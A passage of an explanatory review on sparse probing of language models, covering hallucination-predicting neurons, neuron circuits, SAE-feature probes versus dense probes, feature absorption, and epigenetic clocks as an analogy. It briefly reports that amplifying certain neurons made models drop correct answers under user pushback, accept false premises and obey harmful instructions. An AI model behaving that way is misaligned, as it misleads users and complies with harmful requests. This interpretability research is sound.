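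A broad category can cause a similar jump. "Athlete" may be spread over one neuron for each sport, so each added neuron covers more athletes. This case is fairly easy to recognize because usually only one of the neurons is active for any given athlete, while in superposition all of them should be active together. That check can't distinguish the living female soccer player example from superposition, since its three neurons are also active together.

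In that case, it is better to look at what else activates each neuron. If one responds to women in general, another to living people and another to soccer, the concept is probably a compound. If each neuron also responds to unrelated phrases, that suggests superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, which makes the compound explanation realistic. They also found that their neurons for types of athlete mostly responded to any text about the sport, and that the apparent ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canadian things.

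The extra neurons may also have improved the score just by canceling noise in the first one. The parts of a concept may lie in different layers, in which case a probe on a single layer can't combine them.

### Neurons that predict made-up answers

A hallucination is a plausible but false answer from a language model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucinations in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They selected the neurons as follows:

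1. Ask the model questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and sample ten answers to each one.
2. Keep 1,000 questions that the model always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers incorrectly without ever admitting that it doesn't know.
3. Use GPT-4o to find the tokens in each response that state the answer, as opposed to filler such as "The answer is".
4. Measure each neuron's contribution to its layer's output, averaging it over the answer tokens and separately over all the other tokens.
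5. Train a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to pick out the answer tokens of false responses from everything else, and keep the neurons with positive weights.

The contribution of neuron j at token t is

‖W_j z_j,t‖ / ‖h_t‖

where z_j,t is the neuron's activation, W_j is the vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output for each unit of activation, and h_t is the layer's whole output. This measure gives a low value to a neuron with a large activation that hardly affects the output.

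They chose the penalty strength that maximized the sum of the probe's held-out accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The resulting sets contained between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. For Gemma-3-4B, the set contained about 35 of the model's 348,160 neurons.

Gao and colleagues trained the probes only on TriviaQA and then tested them on three other collections as well. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ contains biomedical ones, and NonExist asks about invented things such as a medicine that doesn't exist. The table gives the percentage of responses that the probes classified correctly, with the result for an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in parentheses:

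| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
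| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On the three collections of real questions, the selected neurons beat the random ones by 7 to 20 percentage points. This is good evidence that the selected neurons carry information about hallucination, and that they remain informative on other factual questions. But 63 to 76% accuracy on NQ-Open and BioASQ would be too low for many uses, and for Llama-3.1-8B the probe did worse than guessing on questions about invented things. Random neurons reached up to 68% on TriviaQA, so some information about hallucination seems to be spread widely through the model. The comparison also lacks a dense probe, which would show how much accuracy is lost by using so few neurons.

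Gao and colleagues also multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading information in the prompt, abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it, and obey harmful instructions. But compliance sometimes fell as the factor grew. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, with hallucination as one result. They say that suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination while keeping the model useful.

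### How far the hallucination neurons carry over

Two later studies had more mixed results. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in six domains: general questions, law, finance, science, moral reasoning and weaknesses in code. Probes had an average AUC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on but only 0.563 in a different one, which is not much better than guessing.

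Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They labeled whole responses, and each probe kept two to nine neurons. For Gemma, the AUC was 0.81 on TriviaQA with nine neurons, 0.97 on BioASQ with eight, and 0.63 on NQ-Open with four. MedGemma scored a little lower on all three.

They also tested Gemma's probes on collections they weren't trained on, and the results depended heavily on the training collection. The TriviaQA probe had an AUC of 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open, where it slightly beat the probe trained on NQ-Open. The BioASQ probe was excellent on BioASQ but reached only 0.63 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on NQ-Open. It may have learned something specific to the biomedical questions.

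These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested transfer between different kinds of tasks. The successful transfers by Gao and colleagues and by Cavus and colleagues were between sets of factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi included tasks as different as moral reasoning and finding flaws in code, where a wrong answer may have little in common with a wrong answer to a trivia question.

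The interventions by Cavus and colleagues had small but statistically significant effects. Suppressing Gemma's nine neurons lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and suppressing MedGemma's seven lowered its accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%. Random neurons from the same layers didn't reproduce the effects, and Cavus and colleagues take this as support that the selected neurons affect the model's behavior.

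That support seems fairly weak. Switching off random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA to 48.2%, which is more than half of the drop seen with the selected neurons. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly in both models, which could mean that any disturbance does some damage. If the selected neurons cause made-up answers, one might expect accuracy to rise when they are off. It may have fallen because the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that became more cautious would score lower. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the interventions harmed the models' general abilities, and they call this the most important next step.

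### Circuits made of neurons

Other recent work starts from a particular behavior of the model and looks for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce it. Researchers have often built circuits from SAE features because they believed that circuits of neurons would be too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges this belief.

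Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the score that the model gives the correct verb form minus the score it gives the wrong one. For each neuron, they estimated its effect on m as

effect = (activation after "The parents" − activation after "The parent") × ∂m/∂v

where ∂m/∂v is how fast m changes with the neuron's activation v. They averaged this over 300 pairs of sentences, kept the neurons with the largest effects and set all the others to their average activations. On 40 new pairs, they measured how much of the behavior survived:

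faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m_none is the value of m when every neuron is set to its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

About 200 neurons, with each neuron counted separately at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which made the circuit about as small as the best circuits of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of MLP layers, where no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating ∂m/∂v removed the remaining difference in size. This method replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations only while estimating ∂m/∂v, and the final test still uses the original model.

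Arora and colleagues also looked at questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 neurons with large effects. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the group for states in general didn't alter the model's top answer.

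One neuron in the group for capitals had an especially large effect. For most of the 50 questions of this kind, rescaling its activation could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, which is direct evidence that the model uses the neuron.

Still, a circuit of 200 neurons is much larger than a typical sparse probe. The circuit contains the neurons that a behavior needs, whereas a probe needs only enough neurons to predict a property, so a probe for plural subjects might work with far fewer. The result supports sparse probing mainly by showing that neurons can be reasonable units to search, even in a model newer and somewhat larger than the Pythia models.

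### Which properties suit a few neurons?

A few neurons reveal a property best when it is common and helps the model predict text. One neuron is often enough to identify the language of a passage or the type of document. Detecting a particular phrase may take a few neurons, because most of the neurons that respond to it also respond to other things. The number needed for grammar varies more, from two dimensions for English tense to several dozen for a typical attribute in BERT.

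A property that is easy for a person to define may not be detectable from a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found no small set of neurons that detects particular prefixes and suffixes, although a dense probe could detect them fairly accurately. They think the model doesn't need such neurons because the token's own vector already contains this information.

Sparse probes failed more clearly at detecting falsehood. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on true and false completions of factual statements to look for a falsehood neuron. Accuracy was poor with few neurons and kept rising until the probes used about 1,024, when it reached 90% in the best layer. Even then, the researchers suspected that the probe detected the model's response to an unexpected completion rather than falsehood itself.

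Hallucination falls somewhere in between. The newer probes need far fewer neurons than the falsehood probe, but they classify answers that the model wrote itself, and their training data leave out questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. A nine-neuron probe with an AUC of 0.81 may be useful for flagging doubtful answers to trivia questions, but the results of Vaddi and Vaddi suggest training and testing a new probe for legal advice or computer code.

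## Do sparse autoencoder features work better?

Probes on SAE features are usually no more accurate than ordinary dense probes, even in conditions where researchers expected them to help most. With about 100 features, they come fairly close to the accuracy of dense probes, and the features' labels can make it easier to see what a probe relies on. Early experiments looked more promising, partly because they compared SAE probes with weak alternatives.

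### Why SAE features might help

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a probe for one property often has to combine several neurons. If a sparse autoencoder had one feature for each concept the model uses, a probe for French would need only the feature for French.

Probing SAE features could help when labeled examples are scarce. A dense probe on the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, one for each dimension. With only 20 labeled texts, many settings of those weights separate the texts perfectly, and most of these settings rely partly on coincidences in those texts. A probe on one SAE feature learns only one weight and a constant. But choosing the feature is risky, because a dictionary can hold a million features and some will match the 20 labels by chance.

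SAE features could also help a probe work on new kinds of text. Suppose the training data are parliamentary speeches, and the French ones mention farming more often. A dense probe for French may give some weight to farming. A feature that responds only to French would ignore the topic, so a probe on that feature should work just as well on novels.

Both arguments assume that the SAE has learned the right concept, and that the feature is active whenever the concept is present.

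### Early results in favor of SAE probes

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described preliminary experiments at Anthropic in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included synthetic prompts and a set they call "human". For each SAE feature, they took its highest activation on any token of the prompt (max-pooling).

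With max-pooling, the features matched or slightly beat the raw activations on the synthetic prompts. The largest gain came on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewritten in base64, a way of encoding data as text. On those prompts, the classifier on SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. Researchers had hoped for this kind of transfer, but the SAE in that test was trained mostly on biology text, so an ordinary SAE might do less well. On the "human" prompts, using only the last token worked better than max-pooling. In an experiment with a larger model, the raw activations slightly beat the features.

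Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the SAE's reconstruction error, and it did about as well as one trained on the features. They suggest, but didn't test, that the training penalty shrinks every feature's activation a little, which leaves a trace of each feature in the error. The result shows that the information about harmful prompts wasn't confined to the features. They describe raw activations as a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

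Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a clearer advantage for sparse autoencoder features. They used three versions of Gemma 2 and focused on safety-related tasks such as detecting toxic comments. They summed each feature's activations over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it was greater than 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these values for every feature in the dictionary.

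Gallifant and colleagues tested probes on toxic comments in five languages. Probes on a full SAE dictionary, with 16,000 features or more, had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90. Probes on the raw activations at the last token scored 0.80 to 0.85, and probes on small sets of SAE features, chosen by difference in class means, scored 0.75 to 0.80. But in a second comparison in the same paper, averaged over many combinations of languages, layers and models, the small sets had a higher mean score than the full dictionary, and their scores varied less.

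Probes trained on English comments transferred only partly to other languages, scoring 15 to 20% lower than probes trained on those languages. Transfer between models worked better. Gallifant and colleagues tried to predict whether Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model trained to follow instructions, would answer a question correctly. Features from the much smaller Gemma-2-2B predicted this nearly as well as the larger model's own features, and sometimes better.

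The main comparison in this study was uneven, because the SAE probes used every token of a comment while the probes on raw activations used only the last one. An insult near the start of a long comment may have little effect on the last token's activations. The SAE probes' advantage could therefore come from using the whole comment rather than from the SAE.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes helps a researcher who already has ordinary probes. Two of them, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had helped develop several of the SAE designs in the study. Their 113 datasets range from easy to very hard, with tasks such as detecting the phrase "living room", picking out basketball players by name, and determining whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page.

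For most tests they used the activations of Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe on these activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the directions in which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbors, which gives a new example the label of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
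- a small neural network

The SAE probes used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features, with k set to 16 for probes that a person could easily inspect and to 128 for better accuracy.

They call their method the "quiver of arrows", with each type of probe as an arrow. For each dataset, it works as follows:

1. Train all the ordinary probes, pick the one with the highest AUC on validation data (examples set aside for making such choices), and record its AUC on the test set.
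2. Add the SAE probes to the options, pick again on the validation data, and record the test AUC of the new choice.
3. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

The difference can be negative. Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test set, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. The researcher would switch to the SAE probe because of its higher validation score, and the test score would fall by 0.01.

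With plenty of balanced training data, the method picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. Average test AUC fell slightly when SAE probes were available.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge the objection that adding several SAE probes at once gives more chances to pick one that did well on the validation data only by luck. They also compared the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test sets, without the selection step, and the SAE probes still did worse on average.

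SAEs with dictionaries of different sizes gave similar results. Probes did better when the SAE had more features active on each input, and for almost all datasets AUC rose with k. Both patterns suggest that sparsity reduces accuracy somewhat. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

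### Harder conditions

It is not surprising that dense probes do well with 1,024 balanced and correctly labeled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE features to be more useful under worse conditions, so they created four:

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
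| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | Test texts translated or otherwise altered | Often worse than logistic regression |

They used the quiver method for the first two conditions. It doesn't suit the other two, because results on validation data with wrong labels, or from the wrong kind of text, don't reliably predict results on the test set, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression instead.

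The result for scarce data most undermines the original hope. With very few examples, the method often picked an SAE probe, but mostly because several probes had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favor of SAEs. Tests on Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of SAEs also showed no gain from SAE probes in the first three conditions.

The test of distribution shift covered only eight datasets, but one of them helps explain what went wrong. A single SAE feature identified the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. Its automatic label mentions living rooms and parlors but not English, so neither the label nor the AUC on English text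 showed that the feature depended on the language.

Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant features caused the drop in AUC on the altered texts. For three of the datasets, they had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were, then removed the least relevant ones. For two datasets, using the top-ranked feature alone raised AUC on the altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052 over using all eight. These gains were small compared with the loss from the shift, so most of the loss seems to come from relevant features that don't generalize to the altered texts.

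The apparent conflict with Anthropic's good result on translated prompts may come from differences in setup. Bricken and colleagues used one task, an SAE trained mostly on the right subject, and a classifier that could use features from the whole prompt. Harmful prompts probably also activate many features, some of which may respond in several languages. Their result shows that SAE features can transfer well, but the results on the eight datasets suggest that researchers shouldn't rely on this.

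### Why a better baseline changed the result

Kantamneni and colleagues then asked why Bricken and colleagues had found an advantage when they had not. One difference was that their own SAE probes used only the last token. They repeated the test with max-pooled SAE features and k = 128 on a random selection of datasets, and counted how often the SAE probe won:

| SAE probes | Ordinary probes | SAE win rate |
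|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

The second row favors SAEs, but its ordinary probes use less of the text. A fair comparison would let them use every token too. Bricken and colleagues also tried max-pooling the raw activations, taking the highest value of each coordinate across all tokens. This works badly, and a small example shows why.

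Suppose the activations have two coordinates, and a property is present at a token when the first coordinate is much larger than the second. One text has activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) at its two tokens, so the property is present at the first token. Another text has (3, 3) and (0, 0), so the property is absent. Taking the maximum of each coordinate gives (3, 3) for both texts, so no probe trained on these maximums can distinguish them. An SAE feature that responds to the first coordinate minus the second would have a maximum of 3 in the first text and 0 in the second.

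Max-pooling suits SAE features because they are zero most of the time and large when something specific is present, but it doesn't suit the coordinates of the residual stream, which mostly have no meaning of their own. A comparison that max-pools both therefore makes SAE features look better than they are.

The fairer alternative is an attention-pooled probe. It learns two lists of weights, q and v, and calculates

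s = Σ_t α_t (v · x_t)

α_t = e^(q · x_t) / Σ_u e^(q · x_u)

where x_t is the activation vector at token t, and u runs over all the tokens. The weights in v read the property at each token, as in an ordinary linear probe. The weights in q determine how much each token counts. In the example, a suitable q would give nearly all the weight to the token with activations (3, 0), and v would then detect the property there. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that pooling of this kind might improve both types of classifier.

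When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the SAE win rate fell by more than half, so much of the apparent advantage of SAE features had come from using the whole text. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because they match 1, 9 and 4 wins in 46 datasets, but the paper gives the number of datasets as 60. With either total, the difference between the second and third rows is only a handful of datasets.

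The same explanation could account for much of the advantage that Gallifant and colleagues found, since they also compared pooled SAE features with last-token probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested one other part of Gallifant and colleagues' method, replacing activations with ones and zeros, and found that it made the pooled SAE probes worse. But their test used 128 max-pooled features, while Gallifant and colleagues used sums over the whole dictionary, so the two results don't directly conflict.

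### Feature absorption

A feature can also fail when the kind of text stays the same. In feature absorption, a general feature does not activate on inputs where a more specific one activates instead. Kantamneni and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Chanin and colleagues, count this among the fundamental challenges for SAEs.

Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that begin with S, with direction g in the activation space. The word "short" also has a meaning of its own, which the model represents with direction h. Both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, and the activation vector on "short" is g + h. The SAE can reproduce this vector exactly in two ways:

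- The feature for S and a feature for the meaning "short" are both active with strength 1. The L1 penalty is 2λ.
- A single feature for "short", with direction (g + h)/√2, is active with strength √2. The L1 penalty is about 1.41λ.

The second option has a lower penalty and an equally good reconstruction. The feature for "short" can include g because that word always begins with S. But the general feature then has to be zero on "short", or the reconstruction would contain too much of g. Training similarly favors the second option in SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active, because it frees one of them to represent something else.

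As a result, the feature for S responds to words that begin with S, except those that have their own features. If these exceptions make up 20% of the S words in a test set, a probe on the general feature has a recall of at most 0.80. Even if the feature never responds to words that begin with other letters, its AUC is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90, because the exceptions tie with all the negative examples at zero.

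A dense probe avoids this problem because it can use g as its weights. Then g · (g + h) is 1, the same as for any other word that begins with S. The activations contain the information, but the SAE divides it among several features.

Adding features improves the sparse probe only slowly, because each absorbed word may need its own feature. Ranking by class means will tend to place these features low, since each is active on few of the examples. This fits the finding that AUC usually kept rising with k, although compound concepts or noisy features would also cause that.

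The missed cases may also be important. An SAE gains the most sparsity by giving common words their own features, so a feature for insults, for example, could fail to activate on the most frequent insult. Someone who looks only at the texts where the feature is active would see only insults and might conclude that it works perfectly.

### Accuracy with 1, 20 and 100 features

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, provide newer figures for several sizes of probe. They used four tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the topic of news stories and the emotion in short messages. They averaged each feature's activation over up to 64 tokens and picked the features with the highest mutual information with the label. They repeated this selection within each round of cross-validation, so the held-out examples didn't influence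 it. The table gives average accuracy over the four tasks, in percent:

| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | 20 random features | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 80.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 55.6 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 48.0 | 79.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 46.8 | 83.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 59.7 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 45.7 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 45.5 | 86.4 |
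| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 46.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 48.3 | 86.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 47.1 | 86.4 |

The dense probe performed best for every model. Probes with 100 features scored 1 to 4 percentage points lower, and probes with 20 features scored 5 to 7 points lower. The selected features beat the same number of random ones by 26 to 34 points, so they carry a lot of information about these properties.

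Single features scored low partly because one number can't do a good job of separating four topics of news stories or six emotions in messages. Pooling again affected the results: with 20 features, accuracy was 8 to 18 points lower using the last token alone than using averages across tokens.

Delisle and Tan trained fairly small SAEs for this study, with four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Larger SAEs might do better, although the number of features made little difference in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues.

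They mainly examine a flaw in how researchers evaluate SAEs. Language models produce a few extremely large activations, in a few dimensions and often at particular tokens, which can make the residual stream vary mostly along one direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance. All other directions together account for only about 0.1%, so an SAE can miss a third of their variance and still explain 99.96% of the total.

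To correct this, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterward. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the error in the other directions fell by 34%, but the accuracy of 20-feature probes rose by only 0.4 points. Accuracy changed by less than one point for every model. The correction did make the features that matter most to the model's output far more consistent across training runs.

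Other researchers have also found that better reconstruction doesn't reliably lead to better probes. Karvonen and colleagues developed SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs that includes sparse probing. Delisle and Tan report that in the SAEBench results, SAEs with a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction didn't reliably do better on measures such as detecting concepts. They also cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt, in which rescaling the activations before SAE training improved sparse probing but worsened reconstruction. SAEBench scores may need to be read with some caution, since Chanin found in 2026 that several SAE benchmark measures are noisy or fail to track whether an SAE has recovered the true features.

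### Predicting GPT-2's mistakes

A small study of GPT-2 shows how an SAE probe can score well for a trivial reason. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features that predict when the model will make a mistake. They gave it 300 prompts in which one person gives something to another, such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", where the correct next word is "Anna". The model failed on 61 prompts.

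They ranked the 24,576 features of an SAE by how strongly their activations differed between failures and successes, and trained logistic regressions on the highest-ranked ones:

| Input to the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Top feature | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 20 features | 0.872 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activations (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

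The top 100 features only matched the raw activations, even though they likely had an advantage. Moghadasi and Ghaderi seem to have ranked the features on all 300 prompts, including the ones they then used for testing.

A single feature reached an AUC of 0.839, but it was active almost only when the object in the prompt was "the keys". An automatic label describes the feature as responding to cryptographic keys. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, but on only 19 of the other 255.

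A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" would catch 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flag 3 of the 239 successes. Its AUC is (1 + 42/61 − 3/239) / 2 = 0.838, so the SAE feature was almost exactly as good as searching for the word. The next nine features added nothing, perhaps because they respond to the same word and so repeat the same information.

To test whether the feature caused the failures, Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed its contribution from the residual stream. Accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one correct answer. They also repeated the analysis on four new sets of prompts. GPT-2 failed on at least 75% of the prompts with "the keys" in each set, but a different feature ranked first in all four. The researchers conclude that the weakness is real but that their single-feature explanation didn't hold up.

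### Compared with other small subsets

Most of these studies compare SAE probes with dense probes. That is the right test for finding the most accurate probe, but it doesn't show whether SAE features work better than other units when a probe can use only a few of them.

Bricken and colleagues compared decision trees trained on SAE features with trees trained on the raw coordinates of the residual stream. Each tree was five levels deep, so it could use at most 31 cut-offs on individual features or coordinates. The trees trained on SAE features were more accurate than those trained on raw coordinates, but less accurate than logistic regression. This supports the idea that SAE features are more meaningful units than the raw coordinates.

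However, those coordinates are largely arbitrary, so MLP neurons would be a harder baseline to beat. Bricken and colleagues expected neurons to be less specific than SAE features but didn't test them. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which SAE features were worse than neurons at separating different kinds of geographic knowledge in GPT-2. Arora and colleagues also found that neuron circuits and SAE circuits were similar in size, so it is still fairly open whether SAE features are better than neurons.

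### Labels and mistakes in the data

SAE features do offer separate parts with readable descriptions, which a dense probe lacks. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists features from many SAEs, with labels that language models wrote based on examples of text that activates each feature. A researcher can look up the 16 features in a probe and see roughly what each responds to.

Sparse autoencoder features can expose problems in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues studied CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, and found a feature that responds to ungrammatical sentences. It was often active on clearly ungrammatical sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go". They had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels.

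They later found that ordinary logistic regression reveals the same labeling mistakes. Most of the sentences labeled grammatical that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical were indeed ungrammatical. The single SAE feature did have an advantage on sentences where the models' vote contradicted the label. It matched the vote more often than a 128-feature SAE probe did, and logistic regression matched it least often. A probe with one feature is probably less able to fit the mistakes in its training labels. But all three were about equally accurate on the full test set, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labeled sentences.

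SAE features can also reveal accidental patterns in training data. In the Anthropic experiments, Bricken and colleagues discovered through one feature that requests for academic formatting were more common in harmless training prompts. They argue that SAE features are especially good for this, because a search based on the raw activations found only phrases that affected the classifiers much less. But that search looked at single coordinates with large weights, which is a poor way to examine a dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues instead ran a whole dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at where its score was highest. They had first noticed an accidental difference in punctuation in one of their datasets through an SAE feature, and the dense probe revealed it too.

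SAE features may still be more convenient, because they already have labels and a probe's features can point to several patterns at once. But the labels can be wrong. One feature with a Neuronpedia-style label for names of researchers and scientific authors identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. Anyone relying on a label should check it against texts that activate the feature and, because of absorption, texts that ought to activate it but don't.

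## How do epigenetic clocks compare?

An epigenetic clock is a formula that estimates a person's age from chemical marks at a small set of places in DNA. Biologists choose those places much as AI researchers choose neurons for a sparse probe, and they have argued for more than a decade about what the result means. Clocks estimate age accurately, often to within a few years, but it is less clear that they measure how well a body has aged, which most users want to know.

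### DNA methylation

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, one of which is cytosine. In DNA methylation, a small tag called a methyl group attaches to a cytosine, most often at a CpG site, where the next unit is guanine. Methylation helps control which genes a cell uses. Newediuk, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Epigenetic Clocks for Wildlife Research*, explain that sites both gain and lose methyl groups over a lifetime. The net result is usually a loss because most sites start out highly methylated.

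On a single strand of DNA, a site either has the tag or doesn't. A blood sample contains many cells, so laboratories measure the share of copies that have it. The usual tool is an array, a chip that tests hundreds of thousands of sites at once. For each site, it produces one light signal from methylated copies (M) and one from unmethylated copies (U), which give the methylation level

β = M / (M + U)

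This level runs from 0 to 1 and changes slowly with age. *Quantifying the stochastic component of epigenetic aging* (Tong, Dwaraka and colleagues, 2024) puts typical changes in one type of white blood cell at less than 5% over 50 years.

### From methylation levels to an age

To build a clock, researchers measure methylation in people whose ages they know and fit an elastic net, the same penalized regression that can select units for a sparse probe. Most sites get a weight of zero. The clock is a weighted sum of the rest:

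estimated age = b + w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + … + w_mβ_m

Two groups, led by Hannum and Horvath, published the best-known early clocks in 2013. According to Li, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Novel feature selection methods for construction of accurate epigenetic clocks*, Hannum's clock uses 71 of more than 470,000 sites measured in blood. Horvath's uses 353 sites and works on many tissues.

Far fewer sites can be enough. Li and colleagues tried many ways of selecting sites on Hannum's data and tested the resulting clocks by cross-validation. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in age that the estimates explain:

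| Sites in the clock | How they were chosen | R² | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 276 | Elastic net on all sites | 0.83 | 3.9 |
| 35 | Filter, then a second selection method | 0.87 | 3.1 |
| 5 | Most often selected across methods | 0.82 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Selected by every method | 0.73 | 4.4 |

The single site is in the gene ELOVL2. The results for one and five sites are probably slightly too good, because the people they were measured on also influenced which sites counted as most popular. On two outside sets of blood samples, the five-site clock had median errors of 4.0 and 5.6 years, compared with 2.7 and 4.2 years for the 35-site clock.

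R² can mislead when compared across different groups of people, and errors in years are easier to compare. The five-site clock's R² was 0.96 on the outside set, where its median error was 5.6 years. That set compared young people with old ones, and a wide age gap makes a high R² easy to reach. On cells from inside the cheek, R² was 0.47, although the median error was 2.3 years.

The early clocks do worse on new samples than their original results suggest. Patel, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the performance and interpretability of epigenetic clocks*, tested several clocks on blood from 665 people aged 18 to 81. Horvath's 2013 clock had a median error of 5.95 years and Hannum's 6.29, although Hannum's had an accuracy of about four years when it was published. A later Horvath clock for skin and blood had an error of 2.82 years. Patel and colleagues' own clock, trained on 7,138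 samples from 14 studies, had an error of 2.07 years. For all the established clocks they examined by age, errors grew after 60.

### Why a perfect clock would be useless

Chronological age is the number of years a person has lived. Biological age, as Mei, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *Misalignment of age clocks*, define it, reflects the damage to tissues, cells and molecules, or the decline in health, over those years. Chronological age supplies the labels for the early clocks because it is easy to look up. Biological age has no such record, so researchers usually take the clock's error as a measure of it:

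age acceleration = estimated age − chronological age

A 50-year-old with an estimated age of 55 would have an acceleration of five years, supposedly because her body has aged faster than usual.

The problem is that training treats this difference as a mistake. Suppose a person's biological age is C + d, where C is chronological age and d is how far the body is ahead of or behind it. Suppose also that a clock's estimate is C + αd + e, where e is random error and α is how strongly the clock responds to d. If d and e are independent and average zero, the mean squared error is

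α² Var(d) + Var(e)

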